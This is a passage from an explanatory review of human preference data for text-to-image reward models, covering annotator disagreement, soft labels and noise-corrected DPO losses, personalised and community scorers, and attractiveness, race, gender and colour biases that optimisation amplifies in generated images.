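The ImageReward scorer matched individual annotators 65.3% of the time, so it could improve by between 0 and 12 points. A reward model trained on Ma and colleagues' later mixture, which has roughly ten times as many pairs, reached only 66.8% on ImageReward's test. The true ceiling on that test may therefore be near the lower end of the range, though a weakness shared by both reward models could also explain the result. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% on HPDv2 doesn't contradict the 78% figure, because many of HPDv2's pairs compare a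 strong generator with a weak one.

The ceiling applies only to predicting an unknown person's choice. A scorer could in principle match the majority's choice every time. A scorer given the voter's identity could also exceed the ceiling, if people's choices follow stable tastes.

### The case that disagreement is error

Error is clearest when one person gives different answers to the same question. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) studied how disabled people want AI images to portray them, and had one community's representative rate some images twice on a five-point scale. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts large differences more than small ones. Differences in taste between people can't explain this disagreement, although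 the representative's view may have changed between sessions. Eldesokey and colleagues found that a better answer format raises agreement, which also suggests that some disagreement comes from the task itself.

If everyone truly prefers the same image in each pair and annotators disagree only because they sometimes pick the wrong one, an agreement rate of 65.3% means each annotator is wrong 22% of the time. A majority vote would then pick the right image 87% of the time with three annotators and 92% with five, at three and five times the cost. ImageReward's figures partly fit this explanation. A single annotator matched the researchers 65.3% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 73.4% of the time. But the majority vote would also match the researchers more often if they shared the majority's taste. The same table lists annotators matching the majority only 53.9% of the time, less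 often than they matched each other. That shouldn't happen if both figures describe the same pairs, so the majority-vote results need some caution.

Developers can also screen the annotators. Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of images, compared the results with their quality checkers' answers, and hired 61% of them, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain why. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward's test set from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. This reduces errors in the test set if disagreement is error, but if it is taste, the test measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of people who share the researchers' taste.

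Another option is to discard doubtful pairs. *PORT* (2026), a paper on language models, describes a method that drops a pair when a reward model gives the two answers scores that are too close. Removing ties is similar, but it can waste much of the annotators' work. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) collected votes on 30,000 pairs of generated videos and had only about 10,000 left after removing ties.

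#### Soft labels

A soft label keeps a doubtful pair but reduces its influence. It replaces "A won" with a probability q that A is really preferred. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the term inside the DPO loss by γ(2q − 1), where γ is a constant. If q is 0.5, the factor is zero and the pair has no effect on the generator. They scale the scores used to compute q so that it never exceeds 0.73. They set γ to 10, so the factor ranges from 0 to about 4.6.

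On SD 1.5, Lu and colleagues' full method raised the median ImageReward score from 0.195 with ordinary DPO to 0.885. Most of the gain came from a better estimate of the denoising path, which alone raised the score to 0.778. Adding soft labels contributed the other 0.11, but even that may not come from the labels being soft, because this step also changed some of the winners. The soft labels came from PickScore, and the method treated the image PickScore scored higher as the winner, even where a person had chosen the other one.

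The stated reason for using soft labels is that human preferences vary, but PickScore gives each image and prompt a single score, learned mostly from single votes. Its q estimates the pooled preference and does not record which people preferred which image. The share of actual votes for each image would be a more direct soft label, but it requires several annotators per pair.

#### Losses that assume a flip rate

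A developer can also correct the loss itself. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that assumes annotators flip each label with a known probability ε:

loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss with the recorded winner, and L(l, w) is the loss with winner and loser swapped. If ε is 0.2, the loss becomes 1.33 · L(w, l) − 0.33 · L(l, w). Let a be the loss under the true label and b the loss under the false label. The recorded label is right 80% of the time, when training uses 1.33a − 0.33b, and wrong 20% of the time, when training uses 1.33b − 0.33a. On average, the b terms cancel and leave exactly a, the loss without labeling mistakes. If ε is 0.5, the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

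The textbook puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, but a single rate would not fit all of HPDv2. If all its disagreement were error, the flip rate would be about 4% for SD 2.0 against GLIDE and 26% for VQGAN+CLIP against FuseDream. Some language-model methods therefore estimate how reliable each preference pair is. *PLC-DPO* (2026) goes further and argues that training should reverse some labels and treat others as showing no preference either way. Debiased DPO doesn't help with this problem because it assumes human labels are right on average.

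#### What flipped labels do to training

*DenseDPO* directly tests how much wrong labels hurt, but it does so on video, so the numbers may not carry over to still images. Annotators judged each second of a pair of clips separately. Wu, Kag and colleagues then trained the same generator with different amounts of these labels, or with some deliberately flipped. The table gives scores from VisionReward, an automatic scorer fitted to human judgments.

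| Labels used | Prompt faithfulness | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
| All | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| All, with 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Half | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| All, with 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

Training on half the labels, with none flipped, gave better scores than training on all of them with 40% flipped, except on the amount of motion. The paper suggests that label quality may matter more than quantity. But training on all the labels with 20% flipped gave better scores on every measure than training on half of them, so discarding half the data to remove a 20% error rate would have made the results worse. The flips were in addition to any mistakes the annotators had already made.

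This is good evidence that random errors do harm, but it doesn't show how much ordinary disagreement is error, because the researchers created these errors themselves.

### The case that disagreement is taste

Imagine a prompt for a harbour at dusk, with one painterly image and one that looks like a photograph. Suppose 60% of people like painterly images and choose the painterly one nine times in ten. The other 40% prefer photographs and choose the painterly one only one time in ten. The pooled rate is

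0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Almost everyone in this example has a strong preference, but a developer who sees 58% would probably conclude that people barely care. The table compares this population with one in which every person is close to indifferent and chooses the painterly image 58% of the time.

| What a developer could measure | Everyone nearly indifferent | Two groups with strong tastes |
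|---|---|---|
| A random person chooses the painterly image | 58% | 58% |
| Two different people agree on the pair | 51% | 51% |
| The same person, asked twice, gives the same answer | 51% | 82% |
| Someone who chose the painterly image also does so in a second, similar pair | 58% | 84% |

If a developer collects one label per pair, each from a new person, they can measure only the first row, which is the same for both populations. More such labels would make the 58% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which population produced it. Asking a second person about each pair doesn't help either, because two strangers agree equally often in both populations. The developer can tell the populations apart only by linking several answers from the same person.

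Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, criticize most datasets for treating variation between people as noise and averaging it away. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which concerns language models, also counts subjectivity as a kind of noise, but argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove it.

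The Bradley–Terry model turns the pooled 58% into a score gap of log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. The real gaps are about 2.2 in favour of the painterly image in one group and 2.2 against it in the other, so the fitted score matches neither group. Training can then amplify this small gap. Under the formula for the best generator given earlier, a gap of 0.32 with β set to 0.1 makes the painterly image 25 times as likely relative to the photographic one as it was before training. That would suit the majority, but the other 40% would more often get an image they reject nine times in ten.

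Error correction makes this worse when annotators differ in taste. A developer who took the 42% minority for mistakes would set the error rate ε to 0.42, and the corrected label would average (0.58 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.84) = 1, as if everyone had agreed. A soft label of 0.58 preserves the split, but it doesn't give the generator any information about which users want which style.

### Rewards for one person

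If tastes differ, a developer could fit a reward to each user. The obstacle is data, since a typical user supplies far too few votes to train a network. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, reduce the problem to 50 numbers per person:

1. A vision-language model checks 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, palette and mood.
2. A second network compresses these attributes into 50 dimensions, and a shared evaluator learns to score any image and prompt on each dimension.
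3. Each user gets a list of 50 weights, and an image's personal score is the weighted sum of its 50 scores.
4. The Bradley–Terry model fits the weights to the user's own votes. Each weight is a shared value plus a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviation small unless the votes support it.

They tested the method on the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most votes, holding out 50 pairs from each. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, and shared weights predicted 69.5%. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group of users, from the group with 11–20 training pairs each to the group with more than 60. A few dozen votes may therefore be enough to fit one person's weights, once the shared evaluator has been trained on thousands of other votes.

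These results are evidence against the idea that disagreement is only random error, because random errors wouldn't help predict a person's next choice. They also fit poorly with the claim in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct variation between users. But part of the gain may come from the subjects users chose. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so someone who asks only for anime portraits may get weights that describe good anime portraits rather than a personal taste. Consecutive votes also share an image, so the same image can appear in a user's training and test pairs. The paper doesn't mention keeping prompts separate between the training and test sets.

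Maerten and colleagues avoided the problem with subjects by having 15 people rate each of about 5,000 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Their predictor needs at most 25 ratings from a new user to place that user among existing users who liked similar images. It ordered pairs of images the way an individual user did 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. For average ratings the two were nearly level, at 68.0% and 67.7%, so the two-point advantage probably comes from using the individual's ratings. That advantage is much smaller than the gain on Pick-a-Pic. The comparison isn't exact, because these users rated single images and gave less data, but it suggests that subject matter explains some of what looked like taste in Bai and colleagues' results.

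A personal reward also has to produce images that the person likes. Bai and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise, using 30 small steps to raise the personal score. The resulting images beat the generator's ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. Adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt gave a win rate of 55.7%. General quality scores barely changed, which suggests a change of style more than a general improvement. However, the users never saw the images. GPT-5.5 judged them using a taste profile it had written from ten of the user's past choices. Maerten and colleagues did ask users, and report that people preferred images optimised for them to images optimised for someone else.

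### Rewards for a community

Some disagreements concern whose judgment should count. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* worked with organisations for people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each community had already gathered 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. One representative then rated about 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model on those ratings.

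The table gives Kendall's tau between each scorer's ratings of new images and the representative's. Tau is 1 when the scorer puts all the images in the same order as the representative and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. LLaVAScore uses a general vision-language model to rate how well an image matches its prompt.

| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, United States |
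|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

HPSv2, which was trained on the choices of general annotators, was almost useless for two of the three communities and only slightly better for the third. The community scorers did best for all three, though their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, which one person could realistically provide.

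The representatives rated single images because they found it hard to compare two pictures that failed in different ways. The study deliberately used one representative per community, because that person had spent time building a consensus with other members. This design respects a community's right to choose who represents it, but it can't reveal disagreement within the community. The next section covers a related dispute over whether general annotators should set one standard of beauty for everybody.

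### Preferences that go in circles

Mixed tastes can also produce majorities that no single score can represent. Suppose three equally large groups rank a painting, a photograph and a cartoon:

- One group prefers the painting to the photograph and the photograph to the cartoon.
- Another prefers the photograph to the cartoon and the cartoon to the painting.
- The remaining group prefers the cartoon to the painting and the painting to the photograph.

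If two thirds of people prefer a painting to a photograph, two thirds prefer the photograph to a cartoon, and two thirds prefer the cartoon to the painting, the majority's preferences form a cycle, even if each person's own preferences are consistent. The Bradley–Terry model gives each image a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Fitted to these votes, the model gives all three images the same score.

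*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead treats training as a game between two generators, in which a generator wins when people prefer its image to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can win more often by changing what it makes. In the example, the equilibrium is to make each kind of image a third of the time, because a generator that always made paintings would lose to one that always made cartoons. In practice, the generator plays against its previous version. The loss resembles DPO's, except that the original reference model is blended with the previous version. An equal blend gave the best overall results.

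The method beat online DPO, which trains on newly generated pairs. On SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, its average win rate over the untuned generator was 77.7%, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. On PartiPrompts, the win rates were 77.0% and 72.0%.

These gains don't show that allowing for circular preferences helps. Hu and colleagues labeled the training pairs by making eight images per prompt, ranking them with five automatic scorers, and taking the images with the best and worst average ranks. An average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the labels for a prompt contained no circles. The improvement more likely comes from measuring progress partly against the previous version, which keeps the original reference model from limiting the generator. The same five scorers also graded the results.

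HPDv2's test data could help to show whether circular majority preferences are common among real people. Ten people ranked nine or ten images for each prompt, so a researcher could count how often the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The count would have to allow for the circles that arise by chance with only ten voters.

### Labels that would separate the explanations

The agreement figures for ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 all compare different people. To measure taste, a researcher also needs to know how often people agree with themselves. If a person's two answers to the same pair are independent apart from that person's leaning, then

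agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance

where the variance measures how much the chance of choosing image A differs from person to person. It is zero if everyone has the same leaning. In the harbour example, people agree with themselves 82% of the time and with others 51% of the time, so 31 of the 49 points of disagreement come from taste and the other 18 from inconsistency.

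The same calculation would be useful for ImageReward, where different annotators disagreed 34.7% of the time. If annotators agreed with themselves only 67% of the time, nearly all of that disagreement would be inconsistency, and repeat labels or a flip-rate correction would make sense. If they agreed with themselves 90% of the time, taste would account for about 25 of the 35 percentage points, and the same correction would mostly erase minority preferences. Self-agreement also limits how accurate a personal reward model can be. By the formula used earlier, self-agreement of 82% would allow an accuracy of up to 90%.

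The experiment would need only 2,000 votes, with two people judging each of 500 pairs twice. If the pairs were spread across many annotators, this would measure how often people agree with themselves and with each other, each to within about four percentage points. The second round should come weeks after the first, so that people are less likely to remember their answers, and should swap the positions of the images, so that a habit of favouring one side of the screen doesn't count as consistency.

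Repeat labels can't reveal a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. Someone who never counts fingers will give the same wrong answer twice, and the calculation will classify it as taste. Researchers could detect such mistakes by including pairs with a known answer, such as an image of three apples and an image of four when the prompt asks for three. Having different people label several qualities would also help, because consistent disagreement about painterly light is much more likely to be taste than consistent disagreement about the number of apples, which points to a misunderstanding.

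## Where aesthetic bias enters and what it does to images

Aesthetic bias is a systematic skew in labels or scores towards certain looks, regardless of the prompt or the image's other qualities. Annotators can share this bias even when they agree with each other and give the same answers weeks later. If nearly everyone who compares two portraits chooses the better-looking person, collecting more votes only makes the result look more reliable. Researchers have traced a bias towards attractive faces from annotators' rankings to the generated images.

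### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study in which 47 people each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator of similar portraits, but the researchers told participants that AI had generated all of them. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

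The main test used only the real photographs, two from each set, so a generator's artifacts can't explain how participants ranked them. For each participant, the researchers averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photograph. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when they judged aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) and fidelity (p = 0.0018). Familiarity had no significant effect, so participants probably weren't just favouring celebrities they recognised. The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure the size of the effect.

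The pull was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028) in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give p of about 0.056, so the effect of the wording is plausible but not firmly established.

The study's main weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Someone who has just put a face first may rate it as more attractive, which would produce the same association without any bias in the ranking. Having a separate group rate attractiveness would remove this problem.

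To estimate the effect on leaderboards, Mannering and colleagues turned the participants' rankings into simulated Elo contests. The more attractive generated faces led the less attractive photographs by 124 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. The more attractive photographs led the less attractive generated faces by only 12 Elo points, but the average attractiveness gap was also smaller, at 10 points compared with 34 in the first contest. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness, so participants apparently gave the photographs little credit for being real. The researchers chose these match-ups to demonstrate a vulnerability, and the 124-point lead doesn't measure the distortion on a real leaderboard such as Arena's.

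#### From votes to scores

The next experiment tested reward models on edited versions of 100 celebrity photographs. The researchers used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as "attractive", "young" or "bushy eyebrows". Four edits for each of 40 attributes gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit. The last two scorers in the table are controls that did not learn from pairwise preferences. Their figures for attractiveness are upper limits, because the paper lists only the five strongest attributes for each scorer and attractiveness isn't among them for the controls.

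| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness edits | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.31 at most, in either direction | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | 0.27 at most, in either direction | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

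An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change the lighting or leave artifacts. The researchers therefore tested HPSv3, which had also learned from real photographs, on two collections of unedited portraits. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. On 50,000 faces from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

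#### From scores to images

Even a weak correlation can have a large effect once a developer optimises for the score, because optimisation favours any feature that raises it. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which raises a reward model's score by adjusting only the generator's starting noise. They optimised the HPSv2.1 score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a separate network to estimate attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, so the reward model gave higher scores to images that contradicted the prompt. For SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

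Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect. Attractiveness rose as the researchers trained SD 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a small face generator against PickScore. Faces became younger and more often female. In a further ReNO test on 300 images, a classifier recorded 61 changes from male to female and only 3 in the other direction. These measurements are imperfect, since the attractiveness network matched the human label on only 81% of its validation photographs, but a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

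#### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they adjust the score S with a simple formula:

Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁

Here A is the predicted attractiveness and Ŝ is the corrected score. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ·I(A; Ŝ)

The first term penalises large changes to the original scores. The second, I(A; Ŝ), is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If a reward model adds about two points as A goes from 0 to 1, a β₀ close to −2 removes most of that advantage.

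The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the highest remaining correlation was 0.11.

This is a simple way to remove the correlation, but it may also remove useful information. A warped jaw is a rendering error that also makes a face less attractive, so the correction could restore points that the image should lose. The reported tests cover the scores, but a generator trained on the corrected scores might still make faces more attractive in ways the attractiveness network doesn't detect.

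### Separating the sources

The face study traces a bias from votes to generated images, but reward models can also acquire bias in other ways. The question voters are asked may encourage it, the images they compare may already contain it, or it may come from the pretrained network used to build the reward model.

CLIP is the most useful control because PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 all started from CLIP networks. Its scores have a correlation with attractiveness of at most 0.27, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 for those three. Preference training therefore seems to have introduced most of the bias towards attractive faces. LAION-Aesthetics is a weaker control because it was built to predict people's aesthetic judgments.

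ImageReward's low correlation with attractiveness may be due to the instructions its annotators received. They judged prompt faithfulness, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images, whereas Pick-a-Pic asked users which image they personally preferred. When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each face, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, while the other four models' correlations remained. But ImageReward also differs in its annotators, images and pretrained network (BLIP). The face study's own comparison of instructions avoids these differences, so it is better evidence that wording has an effect, though the support is modest.

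#### Race and gender

A reward model that scores low on one bias can still be biased in other ways. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from images of people of known race and gender, paired them with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and used ReNO to raise the reward model's score. With ImageReward, 76.1% of the images of non-White people turned into ones that a classifier labelled White. The figure was 89.2% with HPSv2 and 36.2% with CLIP.

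Part of this drift may come from the generators. The researchers had to search for starting noise that produced a non-White doctor from a neutral prompt, so any further change might push the image back towards the generator's usual output. But when they reversed the optimisation to lower the score, the images mostly kept their non-White classification. A return to the generator's usual output alone wouldn't explain that difference. The results suggest that CLIP already had some of this bias and that HPSv2, which started from a CLIP network, had much more. The race classifier also used CLIP's image representation, though, so it may share some of the scorers' errors.

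The effect on gender varies by scorer. Optimisation with ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects male, and optimisation with CLIP turned more than 26% male. The CLIP result fits the face study, where CLIP's score fell with heavier makeup and rose when an edit made a face more male. But HPSv2.1 made faces more female in that study.

Magid and colleagues also scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender. For occupation prompts, the gap in scores between images of women and images of men tended to follow the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. Annotators' taste probably didn't cause this pattern. The images and captions in the pretraining data are a more plausible source, although the study didn't test this.

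The choice of images shown to annotators may matter most for sexualised content. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. Such data could teach a reward model to associate women with sexual images, but nobody has tested this by retraining PickScore without that material.

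#### Typical images and detailed ones

Some biases are already present before preference training. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether scorers favor images with familiar-looking subjects over images that match the prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat but does not follow the branch requirement. Both animals satisfy the prompt, so the branch should decide which image scores higher.

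The table shows how often people and scorers chose the correct image in 300 pairs of each kind. The third group tests stereotypes about religion, nationality and sexual orientation.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIP | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

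CLIP chose the wrong image far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Poor rendering is an unlikely explanation, because the correct and wrong images had almost identical average scores for technical quality. CLIP had never learned from votes between generated images, so its bias can't have come from annotators. PickScore and HPSv2 did little better, which suggests that preference training fixed little of the problem.

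Roy and colleagues asked annotators which image better matched the prompt, so the human result measures faithfulness rather than taste. If they had asked which image people liked more, many might have picked the cat. The wording of the question makes the same difference in any preference collection.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, trace another bias to pretraining. They argue that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP mark down richly detailed images because those networks learned to match pictures with captions. Their approximation for CLIP's score is

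score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. A plain image has 2 more units, so it scores 4 / √(4 × 6) ≈ 0.82. A detailed image has 12 more and scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. The extra texture and background lower the score even though the image shows everything the user asked for.

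To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich prompts from Pick-a-Pic, gave them to newer generators, and compared the resulting images with the original winners. CLIP gave the richer image the higher score 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. CLIP's result is close to chance, which is consistent with a blind spot, but the figures don't support the claim that PickScore generally penalizes detail. Preference training seems to have shifted scores in favor of richer images, against the effect of pretraining. The test also counts the richer image as better, but a user who wants a plain logo would prefer a simpler one.

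### Brightness, colour and composition

Reward models also differ in the general look they reward. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They made 16 versions of each filled-in picture, had a reward model choose the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. They did this with each of nine reward models. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

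*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used GPT-4 to rate the results. With the inpainting model BrushNet, HPSv2 led PickScore by 5.7 points out of 100 on brightness, 8.0 on composition and 10.6 on colour. With FLUX.1 Fill, a newer model, the largest of the three gaps was 1.2 points. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the generator.

The follow-up also looked for the cause in the training data. GPT-4 rated 1,000 winner–loser pairs from each scorer's training set. In HPDv2, HPSv2's training set, winners outscored losers by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training set, no gap was larger than 0.25. The data could reasonably explain HPSv2's leaning, but not why PickScore would favour muted pictures, since the winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic looked about equally vivid.

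The gaps in HPDv2 may not reflect annotators' taste for strong colours either. Many of its pairs compare an image from a weak generator with one from a strong generator. If the stronger generators also made more colourful pictures, annotators could have voted for better drawing and the reward model could still have learned to reward colour. Measuring the gaps in pairs where both images come from the same generator would help separate the two explanations.

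#### What averaging scorers did

To try to cancel these leanings, Shen and colleagues ranked the 16 versions with each of the nine scorers, averaged the ranks, and used the best and worst versions as a training pair. The table shows GPT-4's overall rating of the trained models on BrushBench, a set of inpainting tests.

| Source of the labels | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
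| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank | 82.2 | 84.6 |

PickScore suited BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid, and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plainer. The average came a close second in both cases, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a generator, although the differences on FLUX.1 Fill are small.

Averaging the scores of several models can cancel opposite biases but not shared ones. All five preference-trained models in the face study gave higher scores to more attractive faces, so their average would too. A later version of Yuan and colleagues' method amplified biases that its scorers shared. To offset this, they gave more weight to CLIP and a similar image-and-text network, but they still concluded that averaging might not fully prevent reward hacking.

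### Users who ask for ugly images

A shared aesthetic preference causes the most trouble for users who want the opposite. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue against tuning every generator to one general standard of beauty. An artist may want clashing colours to unsettle the viewer, or a bleak street to express loneliness, and movements such as Dada deliberately used ugliness to respond to war. In their view, a generator that beautifies such images replaces the user's judgment with the developer's. They also object that the average preference belongs to no real person, and that penalising sadness and fear gives a falsely cheerful picture of life.

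One test of reward models started with 300 ordinary image captions, which a language model rewrote to ask for qualities such as poor lighting, dull colours or a negative mood. Generators made one image from each version of a caption, and the reward models had to identify which image better fitted the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgments agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

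| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP have no preference training, so their results show that the prompts weren't too hard for networks of this kind. HPSv3 uses a much larger network but did far worse, possibly because its training data were selected for highly scored photographs and near-unanimous votes, which left little room for unusual tastes. PickScore, however, matched GPT-5-Chat's 85.3%, so preference training doesn't always cause a severe failure. The published figures also imply that the deliberately unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a scorer that always chose the unattractive image would have done very well.

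Guo and colleagues also scored real art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23 from HPSv3, while polished AI images typically receive 10 to 15. About 10,000 artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated images. This evidence is weaker because most of the reward models were trained mainly on generated images and photographs, so low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar material. Even so, training a generator on these scores could steer it away from such styles.

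### When a popular look is a fair default

A default aesthetic can be defended on the grounds that most prompts don't specify a look, so the generator has to choose one. An untuned generator's look isn't neutral either, because it reflects the pictures on the web. If most people who ask for "a portrait of a woman" would be happier with flattering light, supplying it will disappoint fewer users, and those who want something harsher can say so. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, provided it carries out explicit requests, but they reject overriding a minority's requests because the majority has different tastes.

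A developer can check this by sending the generator both a plain prompt and one that asks for the opposite look. The original look is a bias rather than a legitimate default if it persists under the second prompt. The table uses Guo and colleagues' results to compare average HPSv3 scores for images from the plain and rewritten prompts, all scored against the plain prompt. HPSv3 gives higher scores to conventionally beautiful images, so a large drop suggests that the generator followed the request for an unattractive image.

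| Generator | Plain prompt | Request for an unattractive image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1 Dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| SD 3.5 Medium tuned with PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (a version of SDXL tuned for aesthetics) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
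| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux has the clearest bias. For about 64% of the prompts, the image it made when asked for an unattractive result matched that request no better than its ordinary image did. The bias is milder in the version of SD 3.5 Medium tuned with PickScore, whose success rate was not significantly lower than the original's but whose images stayed closer to the conventional look. Playground raised the score for plain prompts by almost three points without reducing the drop in score when an unattractive image was requested. Google's Nano Banana made attractive images for plain prompts and still had by far the largest drop. A model can therefore produce attractive images by default and still follow unusual requests.

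By the same standard, the rise from 0.15 to 0.87 for "a photo of an unattractive face" is a bias, because the user had asked for the opposite. Whether the annotators' rankings are biased depends instead on what they were asked. People who rank attractive faces higher have answered correctly if the question was about their aesthetic preference, but if it was about fidelity, they have judged attractiveness instead. Their votes can therefore be poor evidence of which generator draws faces better, even when they are good evidence of what people like to look at.

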